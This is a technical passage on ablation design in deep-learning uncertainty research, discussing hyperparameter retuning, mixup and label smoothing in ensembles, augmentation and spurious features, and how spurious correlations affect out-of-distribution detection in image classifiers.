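This objection matters less to someone who wants to use one of these methods, since they would tune it too. If the tuned version does no better than ERM, they can use ERM instead.

The same choice arises whenever researchers remove a component: they can keep the other settings fixed or tune them again. Let $s(1,h)$ be the score with the component and hyperparameters $h$, and $s(0,h)$ the score without it, where higher is better. Let $h_1$ be the best hyperparameters with the component in place. The two possible effects are

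$$\Delta_{\text{fixed}} = s(1,h_1) - s(0,h_1), \qquad \Delta_{\text{retuned}} = s(1,h_1) - \max_h s(0,h).$$

The best score without the component is at least as high as the score without it at $h_1$, so $\Delta_{\text{retuned}}$ cannot exceed $\Delta_{\text{fixed}}$. Suppose a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.87 with a component and, without it, 0.84 at the same learning rate and 0.86 at a better one. The component adds 0.03 to AUROC with fixed settings and 0.01 after retuning. The fixed comparison measures how much this particular system depends on the component. The retuned comparison is the fairer basis for recommending the component because it measures how much the component improves the best available system.

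The inequality assumes that the search finds the best settings and uses the same score as the final comparison. UIMNET tries only five settings and selects among them by likelihood, but it reports OOD results as AUROCs. The random draw of settings and the choice among them therefore both add noise to every measured effect. This is probably one reason why ERM, OC and RND, three versions of the same classifier, differ by as much as 0.010.

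Tuning can also produce a lead that disappears when the test changes. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs at the second of five severity levels. It was the only method tuned to detect corruptions of that severity. At the third level, two kinds of ensemble did better, and at the fourth and fifth it did worse than an ordinary network, even though stronger corruptions should be easier to detect.

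## Changing the data augmentation

Data augmentation randomly edits training images, so a network rarely trains on the same image twice. Most of these edits don't change the label. For example, a flipped photo of a cat is still labeled "cat". Mixup changes the label as well as the image, and label smoothing, which is often used alongside augmentation, changes only the label. These methods can therefore improve an uncertainty score either by changing which features the network learns or by training it to give lower probabilities. Switching the augmentation on and off measures both effects together.

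### How mixup and label smoothing soften labels

Mixup takes two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and trains on a blend:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label $y$ is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and the loss is lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities. The proportion $\lambda$ is random. In a common setting it is uniform between 0 and 1, so the larger share averages 0.75.

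Label smoothing with coefficient $\alpha$ gives the true class a target of $1-\alpha$ and divides $\alpha$ equally among the other classes. A network that fits these targets perfectly with $\alpha = 0.1$ has a confidence of 0.9 on every training image. If it keeps that confidence on test images and gets 96% of them right, it is underconfident by 6 percentage points.

Softer labels often help a single network, as they did in UIMNET before temperature scaling, because ordinary training tends to make networks overconfident.

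### Mixup inside an ensemble

Like mixup, ensembles usually improve calibration, but Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* that combining the two can give worse calibration than an ensemble alone. They used a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

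They tried three kinds of ensemble. A deep ensemble averages four separately trained networks, and MC dropout averages 20 passes through one network. BatchEnsemble has four members that share most of their weights. Member $k$ multiplies each shared weight matrix $W$, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors of its own:

$$W_k = W \circ (r_k s_k^\top)$$

Mixup raised accuracy and worsened calibration for all three. The table gives ECE for two of them, along with a smaller test on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Wen and colleagues designed CAMixup, a modified form of mixup, to correct the calibration problem.

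| Ensemble and data | Accuracy, without → with mixup | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup | ECE with CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% → 97.0% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.9% → 83.1% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.7% → 97.1% | 0.78% | 6.15% | 1.92% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 82.7% → 83.9% | 2.1% | 9.42% | 5.22% |
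| BatchEnsemble, ImageNet | 77.0% → 77.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The increases on CIFAR are far larger than the variation between seeds, which was at most 0.5 percentage points for BatchEnsemble. Two other calibration measures, designed to reduce the bias in ECE, ranked the CIFAR-10 methods in the same order. The increase on ImageNet was 0.1 points, which is too small to support Wen and colleagues' claim that the same problem occurs there.

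ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but on CIFAR-10 the error rate and ECE together show that the BatchEnsemble with mixup is mainly underconfident. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfident bins can contribute no more to ECE than the model's error rate. The model gets 3.0% of images wrong and has an ECE of 6.4%, so at least 3.4 points must come from underconfident bins. On CIFAR-100, Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy minus confidence across the bins. Only the networks trained with mixup were underconfident, and the ensemble was more underconfident than the single network.

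To test whether softened labels had raised the ensembles' ECE, the researchers replaced mixup with label smoothing, which softens labels without blending images. ECE rose again, especially with a smoothing coefficient of 0.2 or more. They also tested AugMix, which combines several randomly edited copies of an image and keeps the original label. On CIFAR-10, AugMix lowered the BatchEnsemble's ECE to 1.02%, but adding mixup raised it to 1.71%.

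An augmentation that keeps the labels intact can still worsen calibration. On CIFAR-100, AugMix raised the deep ensemble's ECE from 2.1% to 5.13%. Wen and colleagues recommend AugMix for deep ensembles because it was the best calibrated augmentation they tried, but the plain ensemble was better calibrated on this dataset.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members and member $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_{m,k}$. For any class, a member's probability is at most that member's top probability. The same must hold for the averages, so

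$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \max_k p_{m,k}.$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal only if the members share a top class. Otherwise, the ensemble is less confident than its members are on average.

Let $g$ be mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. Then

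$$g_{\text{ensemble}} = g_{\text{members}} - (\text{drop in confidence}) - (\text{gain in accuracy}).$$

The drop is never negative, and accuracy usually rises, although it is not guaranteed to. Averaging therefore tends to lower $g$, which corrects overconfidence up to a point but makes underconfidence worse.

For example, take 100 images, two classes and three networks that are each right on 80 images. All three agree on 70 images and are right on 64 of those. They split two against one on the other 30, and the majority is right on 18 of those. The ensemble therefore gets 82 right. If every network always has confidence $c$, the ensemble's confidence is $c$ when they agree and $(1+c)/3$ when they split.

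| Confidence of each network | ECE of each network | Mean confidence of the ensemble | ECE of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (ordinary labels) | 0.15, overconfident | 0.86 | 0.04, overconfident |
| 0.75 (softened labels) | 0.05, underconfident | 0.70 | 0.12, underconfident |

The answers are the same in both rows. Softening makes each network better calibrated and the ensemble worse calibrated.

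The UIMNET results of Belghazi and Lopez-Paz follow this pattern. Without temperature scaling, replacing one ResNet-50 with an ensemble of five cut ECE from 0.050 to 0.030 for ordinary training but raised it from 0.035 to 0.131 for softened labels. This is only a loose check, because the ensemble combines all five hyperparameter trials, while the single model is the best of them. The inequality compares an ensemble with the average of its own members, so some of the increase could come from members with worse settings than the selected model. Each member's mean confidence and accuracy would show how large that share is.

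### Applying mixup only to overconfident classes

CAMixup switches mixup on or off for each class during training:

1. Set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation.
2. After each pass through the training data, measure the accuracy and mean confidence for each class on the validation images.
3. If accuracy is higher than confidence, the network is underconfident on that class, so train on its images without mixup in the next pass.
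4. Otherwise, use mixup for that class as usual.

Over 250 passes through CIFAR-10, the BatchEnsemble used mixup less than 10% of the time for cars and ships and more than 80% of the time for cats and dogs. CAMixup kept most of mixup's gain in accuracy, losing at most 0.2 points, and the BatchEnsemble's ECE was lower than without mixup.

CAMixup only partly fixed the calibration of deep ensembles, whose ECE stayed well above that of the plain versions. This is probably because each network corrects its own confidence during training, without information about the other members. Even if each one is well calibrated, averaging them still tends to produce underconfidence. Wen and colleagues found that temperature scaling further reduced the ECE of CAMixup ensembles on ordinary test images, but not on corrupted ones.

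The effect of mixup on calibration also reverses on corrupted images. Wen and colleagues tested the ensembles on copies of the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. On these images, mixup lowered the BatchEnsemble's average ECE from 12.9% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.1% to 8.8% on CIFAR-100. Networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted images, so lowering their confidence helps. An ablation on only clean or only corrupted images would have missed this interaction between augmentation and test data.

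### A different augmentation for each member

In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) got better results from combining augmentation with an ensemble. They trained four-member BatchEnsembles on CIFAR and gave each member a different strength of augmentation. In the control runs, they gave all members the same strength or shuffled the strengths among the members before every update.

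They did this with AugMix and with adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes chosen to increase the training loss. They also tried stochastic depth, which randomly skips parts of the network and is therefore a change to the model instead of the images. The table gives ECE in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
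| Plain BatchEnsemble | 1.57 | 5.04 | 13.2 | 19.9 |
| AugMix, different strengths | 1.41 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 10.2 |
| AugMix, same strength | 1.48 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial, different strengths | 1.29 | 4.75 | 13.2 | 18.9 |
| Adversarial, shuffled strengths | 1.34 | 4.49 | 14.3 | 19.9 |
| Stochastic depth, different strengths | 1.45 | 8.50 | 14.2 | 24.7 |
| Stochastic depth, same strength | 1.70 | 9.91 | 15.6 | 28.7 |

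Different augmentation strengths gave the lower ECE in 11 of the 12 comparisons. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its tables and conclusion support this result.) By the averaging argument, different strengths should help when members are overconfident, because members trained differently should disagree more often, and disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. This fits the results on corrupted images, where different strengths gave the lower ECE in all six comparisons.

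For AugMix, though, most of the improvement came from the augmentation itself. Using it at the same strength for every member cut ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 13.2% to 4.39%, and varying the strength lowered it by only another 0.09 points. The AugMix control also differs from the varied ensemble in average strength, not just in variation, because its members all have strength 3 while the varied strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 average 2.5. The adversarial control is cleaner because it shuffles the same four strengths. Stickland and Murray report no spread over seeds, so the smallest differences could be noise.

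The contrast with Wen and colleagues' results is probably due more to labels than to diversity. AugMix and adversarial perturbations do not change the labels, and even when their strengths were not varied, the ensemble's ECE was usually no higher than that of the plain BatchEnsemble.

Stickland and Murray also found that, with AugMix at varied strengths, leaving one image in eight unedited lowered ECE from 1.38% to 1.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.07% to 4.47% on CIFAR-100. But on corrupted CIFAR-10, ECE was slightly lower when they edited every image.

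### How augmentation can weaken a spurious feature

Augmentation can also change what a network relies on. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, tested this on the cat and dog photographs of CIFAR-10. They generated one row of random pixel values and added it to some of the training images as a spurious feature. In one version, the row was at height 9 out of 32 in cat images and height 22 in dog images. A network could therefore classify these images by the row's position alone.

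They compared three ways of preparing the training images:

- **No augmentation:** Crop every image to its central 28 × 28 pixels.
- **Random crop:** Cut out a random 28 × 28 region in each pass, which shifts the row and the animal together.
- **Moving only the row:** Shift the row up or down by as much as two pixels in each pass, then take the central crop.

Moving only the row is a valuable control because it leaves the animal's pixels where they were. Random cropping might help because the network sees the animals in more positions, which is unrelated to the spurious feature.

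The test images had no planted row. Both augmentations could raise test accuracy, even though the row stayed in its half of the image and still identified the class. Random cropping sometimes helped more than moving the row, presumably because it also varied the position of useful features. When the rows started at heights 15 and 16, the shifted positions overlapped between the classes, and accuracy with augmentation stayed about the same regardless of how many training images had the row.

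Shen and colleagues explain this by the speed of learning. In a simplified two-layer network, let $g$ be how strongly a filter responds to a feature and $\rho$ the share of training images with that feature. Early in training, ignoring constants,

$$g'(t) = \rho\,g(t)^{q-1},$$

where $q \ge 3$ depends on the activation function. With $q=3$ and a starting value of 0.01, $g$ reaches 1 at time $99/\rho$. A feature in half the images takes 198 units of time, and one in 5% of them takes 1,980. Once the network fits its training images, the gradients become small, so it may never learn the slower feature. For a spurious feature, the speed depends on the difference between its shares in the two classes.

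Moving the row makes it harder to learn, since each position appears about a fifth as often. Shen and colleagues proved that augmentation can help a network learn rare useful features before it memorises random noise in individual images. For spurious features shared by many images, they give only an informal argument, so the evidence comes mainly from the cat and dog experiment, which measured accuracy but not calibration.

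### Softer probabilities or less reliance?

If calibration improves after augmentation, the network may rely less on a spurious feature, or it may just be less confident. For example, the bird classifier that responds only to the background, a less confident copy of it, and a third classifier that has learned more about the birds are all right 95% of the time on the usual backgrounds.

| Classifier | Confidence | ECE, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds | ECE, random backgrounds |
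|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.95 | 0 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Background only, softened | 0.75 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Relies less on the background | 0.95 | 0 | 80% | 0.15 |

Just softening the probabilities cuts the classifier's ECE on random backgrounds from 0.45 to 0.25, but raises it on the usual backgrounds. The classifier still ignores the birds. The mixup ensembles showed a similar pattern, with worse ECE on ordinary photographs and better ECE on corrupted ones. Their accuracy on the corrupted images also rose, by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 points on CIFAR-100, so mixup did more than soften the probabilities. But blur and noise don't isolate any one spurious feature, so the gain in accuracy isn't evidence about reliance on backgrounds.

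Two additions to the ablation would separate the explanations. The first, which needs no training, is to raise the temperature of the network trained without augmentation until its mean confidence on ordinary test images matches that of the network trained with it. This changes neither the network's answers nor what it relies on to choose them. If its ECE improves as much as the augmented network's, lowering confidence is enough to explain the gain.

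The other is a test in which only the spurious feature changes. For the cats and dogs, this means testing every image twice, once with the planted row at the usual height for its class and once with it at the other class's height. A network that relies less on the row should lose less accuracy when the row moves to the other class's height. Adding the training run in which only the row moves would then show whether weakening this feature is enough to produce the improvement in calibration.

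An improvement in AUROC is harder to attribute to softening because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Training on softened labels can also change that order, but it doesn't always improve it. In UIMNET, it gave the lowest AUROC of the seven methods on ResNet-50.

### Do rankings hold under other augmentations?

Papers often compare methods under a single augmentation, so it is unclear whether the best method would change under another. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared seven forms of adversarial training under four augmentations, with three seeds each. Adversarial training trains a network to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. The networks could abstain when uncertain.

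Basic is a conventional, weak augmentation, Cutout hides part of each image, and AutoAugment uses a learned set of edits. The fourth is AugMix. The main metric, AUGRC, is the probability that a random image gets a wrong answer with higher confidence than another random image, counting ties as half. The other image's answer may be wrong or right, which gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}),$$

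where $a$ is accuracy and AUROC is for right against wrong answers. Lower is better. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a large network, multiplied by 100 and averaged over clean and attacked images:

| Method | Basic | Cutout | AutoAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV-AT | 6.45 | 6.53 | 6.34 | 6.75 |
| AT | 7.56 | 7.64 | 8.25 | 7.93 |
| AT-AWP | 7.30 | 8.12 | 8.26 | 8.41 |
| TRADES | 8.32 | 7.89 | 7.88 | 9.85 |
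| TRADES-AWP | 7.42 | 7.37 | 7.46 | 8.45 |
| IKL-AT | 7.38 | 8.43 | 7.72 | 8.46 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 8.85 | 7.98 | 7.83 | 9.38 |

EV-AT, the method that Sournac and colleagues propose, ranks first under all four augmentations, but the order of the other six methods changes a great deal. AT-AWP is second overall with Basic and last with AutoAugment, and IKL-AT drops from third with Basic to last with Cutout. Among these six, the rank correlation between Basic and Cutout is −0.37.

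Some of this reshuffling is noise. With Basic augmentation, the scores of AT-AWP, IKL-AT, TRADES-AWP and AT are within 0.26 of one another, and the standard deviations over seeds are as high as 0.36. TRADES with AugMix has a standard deviation of 1.40, so its last place is uncertain. But IKL-AT's score worsened by 1.05 from Basic to Cutout, and its standard deviation was below 0.1 in both. Sournac and colleagues list one set of hyperparameters per method, so retuning for each augmentation might restore some of the original order.

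EV-AT's lead is also less secure on other data and networks. Across two datasets, two network sizes and four augmentations, it has the best AUGRC in 13 of 16 combinations. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network and Basic augmentation, it scores 18.02 and loses to IKL-AT, which scores 17.52 (lower is better). On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, it loses narrowly to plain AT under both Cutout and AutoAugment.

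The formula for AUGRC also shows why these scores should be reported with accuracy and AUROC. In one set of EV-AT results with AugMix, accuracy under attack is 56.15% and AUROC is 0.959. The first term of the formula, which depends only on accuracy, contributes 9.6 of the total AUGRC of 10.6. IKL-AT's AUGRC under attack is 12.3, and about four fifths of the gap comes from the second term, mainly because IKL-AT's AUROC is only 0.906. EV-AT's score therefore mostly reflects how many mistakes it makes, but its advantage over IKL-AT comes mostly from ranking its own mistakes better.

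## Training on data with a planted spurious correlation

Shen and colleagues planted a row of pixels in photographs of cats and dogs and varied the augmentation. Researchers can also keep the augmentation fixed and vary how often the planted feature agrees with the label, retraining the network and repeating the same tests at each setting. Because they know what they planted, the results are easier to interpret than those of most ablations of training data.

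Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this design to test whether spurious correlations make OOD images harder to detect. Their main claim is that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection. The evidence for this is good on one of their three datasets, mixed on another and very weak on the third.

### Spurious and non-spurious OOD images

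Ming and colleagues model an image as

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e),$$

where $z_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the invariant features, which belong to the class, such as the shape of a beak. The environmental features $z_e$, such as the background, may be spurious. The function $\tau$ turns both into pixels.

Ming and colleagues call an image of an unknown class spurious OOD if its environment is familiar from training, and non-spurious OOD if its environment is also new. For a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, a boat on a lake is spurious OOD and a cat indoors is non-spurious OOD. A network that has learned to associate water with waterbirds might confidently classify the boat as a waterbird.

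### Waterbirds at three correlations

Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds on photographs of land or water from Places, a large collection of scenes. Ming and colleagues set the correlation

$$r = P(\text{water} \mid \text{waterbird}) = P(\text{land} \mid \text{landbird})$$

to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.5, the background carries no information about the bird. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18 four times at each setting. Their spurious OOD images were land and water scenes from Places, so these differ from the ID images mainly in having no bird. The non-spurious images came from iSUN and LSUN, which are also collections of scenes, and from SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers.

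As the confidence score they used the energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high when at least one logit is high. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with standard deviations over the four runs:

| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious (Places) | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 74.39 ± 12.50 |
| iSUN | 19.69 ± 10.66 | 43.22 ± 12.50 | 57.40 ± 15.54 |
| LSUN | 22.60 ± 12.08 | 43.30 ± 16.66 | 52.68 ± 13.70 |
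| SVHN | 15.32 ± 5.05 | 25.53 ± 8.11 | 43.89 ± 23.80 |

FPR95 rose for all four sets of images, but the runs vary so much that some of the rises could be chance. For two settings with four runs each and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{4} + \frac{s_2^2}{4}}.$$

From $r = 0.5$ to $r = 0.9$, the figure for the spurious images rose by 14.5 points (standard error 8.8). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 36 points, so the data are compatible with both a large effect and no effect. The figure for iSUN rose by 37.7 points (standard error 9.4), with an interval from about 15 to 61. LSUN also shows a clear rise, and SVHN is borderline. These intervals treat the runs as independent. If runs at different settings shared seeds, a paired comparison might be more precise.

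On Waterbirds, the main claim holds for unfamiliar scenes but is still unresolved for spurious OOD images, the case that motivated the experiment. Almost all of the increase for spurious images occurred between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, and strengthening the correlation to 0.9 added only 0.2 points.

Ming and colleagues also conclude that spurious OOD images are much harder to detect than non-spurious ones. This holds at all three settings, but the correlation can't be the main reason. At $r = 0.5$, where the background is uncorrelated with the label, the network already accepted 60% of the spurious images and an average of 19% of the others. More likely, the spurious images are harder to detect because a Places photograph looks like an ID image without the bird. As the correlation rose, the gap between the two kinds shrank from 41 points to 23. If a growing reliance on the background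 were the main cause, the gap should have widened. It had room to widen, since FPR95 for the spurious images was still 20 points below 95%, the value expected when the score doesn't separate OOD images from ID ones.

### Why unfamiliar scenes might be affected most

When the training set size is fixed, raising the correlation also reduces the number and variety of examples in which the background is misleading. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the group sizes in its own versions of Waterbirds, which have 4,795 training images at both 50% and 90% correlation. Between the 50% and 90% versions, the number of birds on the mismatched background falls from 1,853 to 369 in the larger class and from 545 to 111 in the smaller class.

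In Ming and colleagues' experiments, ID accuracy also fell, from 96.9% at $r = 0.5$ to 94.7% at $r = 0.9$. This drop suggests that the ID test set contained more mismatched birds than the training set did, because a more predictive background should help on test images that have the same correlation.

That would also affect FPR95, whose threshold depends on the least confident 5% of ID images. If training at a high correlation lowers the scores of mismatched birds, the threshold must drop to accept 95% of ID images, and more OOD images of every kind then pass. This could explain why iSUN was affected so strongly without sharing any background with the training data. It also fits the iSUN results between $r = 0.5$ and $r = 0.7$, where AUROC stayed at about 91.8% while FPR95 more than doubled, as expected if only the lower tail of the ID scores moved. Plotting the scores of the four bird groups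 separately would test this explanation.

### Coloured digits and hair colour

ColorMNIST gives cleaner evidence. The ID classes are handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. Zeros appear on red and purple with probability $r$ each, and ones appear on green and pink in the same way. There are four colours, so $r = 0.25$ means no correlation, and $r = 0.45$ means that 90% of the digits have one of their own class's colours. The spurious OOD images are other digits on the same four colours.

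| OOD images, FPR95 in percent | r = 0.25 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious (other digits) | 5.40 ± 1.81 | 13.5 ± 1.90 | 30.45 ± 10.42 |
| Non-spurious, average of three sets | 0.17 | 0.44 | 7.65 |

The total rise for the spurious images was 25 points, with a standard error of 5.3, and the rise at the first step alone was six times its standard error. The gap between spurious and non-spurious images widened, unlike on Waterbirds. ID accuracy was at least 99.97% throughout, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the result. This is the best support for the main claim, although the task is very simple and these networks, unlike the others, had no pretraining.

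Ming and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to distinguish grey hair from other hair. In the training data, about 80% of the grey-haired people were men and about 80% of the others were women. Bald men served as spurious OOD images because they have the correlated feature but no hair. FPR95 was 71.28% at this correlation and 70.18% after subsampling reduced the correlation to 70%. The difference of 1.1 points is half its standard error, so it is no evidence of an effect, but the two correlations were too similar for a strong test. Ming and colleagues did not reduce the correlation further because the remaining training set would have been too small.

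They also checked which class the networks chose for the spurious images. On Waterbirds, the networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. On CelebA, the networks classified 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. These figures are direct evidence that the networks respond to the background or to gender when the class features are absent. They don't measure how much the background affects the prediction when a bird is present. The same percentages for a network trained at $r = 0.5$ would show how much of the response comes from the correlation.

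### Five scores on the same networks

The experiments so far used one confidence score. Ming and colleagues also compared five scores at a high correlation, without retraining. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability. The Gram-matrix score checks whether the products between pairs of features stay within the range found in the training data. Like the Mahalanobis score, it uses the network's internal features, while the other three use its outputs. Each cell gives FPR95 for spurious and then for non-spurious OOD images:

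| Score | ColorMNIST, r = 0.45 | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.0 / 3.2 | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 |
| ODIN | 38.1 / 1.9 | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 |
| Energy | 30.5 / 7.7 | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0 / 0.0 | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 |
| Gram matrix | 4.3 / 0.1 | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 |

Switching to a feature-based score nearly solves the problem for non-spurious images. On Waterbirds it cuts FPR95 from 47.5% to less than 1%, so the features still separated these images from in-distribution ones, even if the correlation affected the outputs. For spurious images, the gain is large on ColorMNIST, modest on Waterbirds and absent on CelebA, where the energy score does best.

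### How a background can produce high confidence

Ming and colleagues support their experiments with a proof that some spurious OOD inputs receive arbitrarily high confidence. They assume two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, with a share $\eta$ of inputs in the first, and features with Gaussian distributions:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

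The data come from several environments. The class features follow the same distribution in all of them, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose there are no more environments than there are dimensions in $z_e$, and that the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. Then there is a direction $p$ of length 1 for which $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ equals the same positive number $\beta$ in every environment.
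2. A classifier that uses $z_{\text{inv}}$ and $p^\top z_e$ therefore has the same optimal weights everywhere. It can even have a lower error than a classifier that uses only the class features. A training method that searches for features with the same optimal classifier in all environments has no reason to reject it.
3. For this classifier, the log-odds of $y = 1$ are

$$\frac{2\mu_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2} + 2\beta\, p^\top z_e + \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

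4. Take an OOD input whose class features are orthogonal to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, which means that they favour neither class. The first term is zero, so only the background and the class shares count. The classifier then gives $y = 1$ any chosen probability $c$ when

$$p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\frac{c(1-\eta)}{\eta(1-c)}.$$

With balanced classes and $\beta = 1$, a confidence of 0.99 requires $p^\top z_e = 2.30$. If $\sigma_e$ is also 1, the backgrounds paired with $y = 1$ have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 along $p$, so about one in ten of them reaches 2.30.

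The proof shows only that such inputs exist, which is a weak conclusion because any logistic classifier that gives some weight to an unbounded feature has them. The theorem doesn't give their frequency or include the correlation $r$. OOD inputs with high confidence may also still be detectable, because ID inputs have evidence from both the class and the background and tend to get even higher confidence.

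The same model does give a more useful prediction if one calculates AUROC. Let $a = \|\mu_{\text{inv}}\|/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ be the strength of the class features and $b = \beta\sigma_e$ that of the background, with equal classes and the same $b$ in all environments. ID accuracy is then $\Phi(\sqrt{a^2+b^2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the OOD images have ordinary ID backgrounds and no evidence for either class:

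| Class features, a | Background, b | ID accuracy | AUROC for ID against spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 98.7% | 0.63 |

Both classifiers are equally accurate on ID images, but the one that gets most of its evidence from the background is far worse at detecting images without a bird. The calculation depends on Gaussian features and an optimal linear classifier, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how large the effect would be in a real network. ColorMNIST seems to show the same effect.

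### Separating the correlation from the size of the minority groups

A simple control would keep the minority images and add only to the others. The first run would use a balanced training set based on the group sizes of Zohrabi and colleagues at 90% correlation, with 111 images for each background in the smaller class and 369 for each in the larger one, 960 in all. The second run would add matched birds until the correlation reaches 90%. More training data normally helps, so if detection gets worse, the correlation is a much more likely cause than a shortage of mismatched birds. Both runs should use the same ID test images, since these set the threshold, and report accuracy for each of the four groups.

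Reweighting is another control, and it needs no new images. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply the loss on each training image by

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid z)},$$

where $z$ is the background. With equal classes and a correlation of 0.9, a matched bird gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a mismatched bird gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. This removes the correlation from the weighted data while leaving the images the same, so a comparison with the unweighted run isolates the correlation better than a new training set does. The mismatched birds are still few, however, and a network can memorise them.

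The method needs a record of each image's background. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) avoids this requirement by treating everything outside a central square of the image as the background. Its version of Waterbirds also has equal numbers of the two classes and a test set with the correlation reversed, so a model's reliance on the background is easy to see in its accuracy.

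Zhang and Ranganath repeated the main experiment at correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For output-based scores, they found the same trend as Ming and colleagues, and detection of spurious OOD images was sometimes at or below chance. This strengthens the main claim where the original four runs were inconclusive. They also found that results on Waterbirds depend on the seed used to generate the dataset, so four training runs on one generated dataset would understate the uncertainty.

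Detection with the Mahalanobis score, by contrast, was fairly stable across correlations but often poor. Zhang and Ranganath explain that the features contain the background whether or not it predicts the label, while the correlation changes how much the output depends on the background. They used only the last hidden layer. Ming and colleagues had combined all layers, which requires some OOD images for validation and may explain part of their feature-based scores' advantage.

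Zhang and Ranganath propose training with the reweighted loss for output-based detection. For feature-based detection, they add a penalty that discourages the features from carrying information about the background. They report substantial improvements for spurious OOD images and no decline for other OOD images. Ming and colleagues had less success with five training methods designed to make models ignore the environment. The best method, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, lowered FPR95 for spurious images on Waterbirds from 74.2% to only 70.8%. But with four runs per method, the confidence interval is about 21 points either way, so their experiment could have missed a considerable improvement.

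### Features from a network that never saw the correlation

Zohrabi and colleagues avoid much of the problem by not training the network on the biased data at all. Their method, SPROD, takes features from a pretrained network and summarises each class by one or more prototypes, which are average feature vectors:

1. Scale every training image's features to length 1 and average them within each class.
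2. Assign each training image to the nearest prototype. Within a class, compute separate averages for the images assigned correctly and for those assigned to each wrong class.
3. Reassign the images of the class to the nearest of these new prototypes, and average again.

The confidence score is the distance to the nearest prototype, and a smaller distance means more confidence. Step 2 assumes that a landbird assigned to the waterbirds probably has water behind it. If so, the method finds the minority groups without background labels. In an ablation on Waterbirds, the plain averages from step 1 did about as well as the full method at 50% correlation, and the refinement became useful at 90%.

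The table compares SPROD with three other scores on spurious OOD images, using a ResNet-50. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to nearby training images. Values are AUROC in percent:

| Score | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 38.5 | 46.0 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
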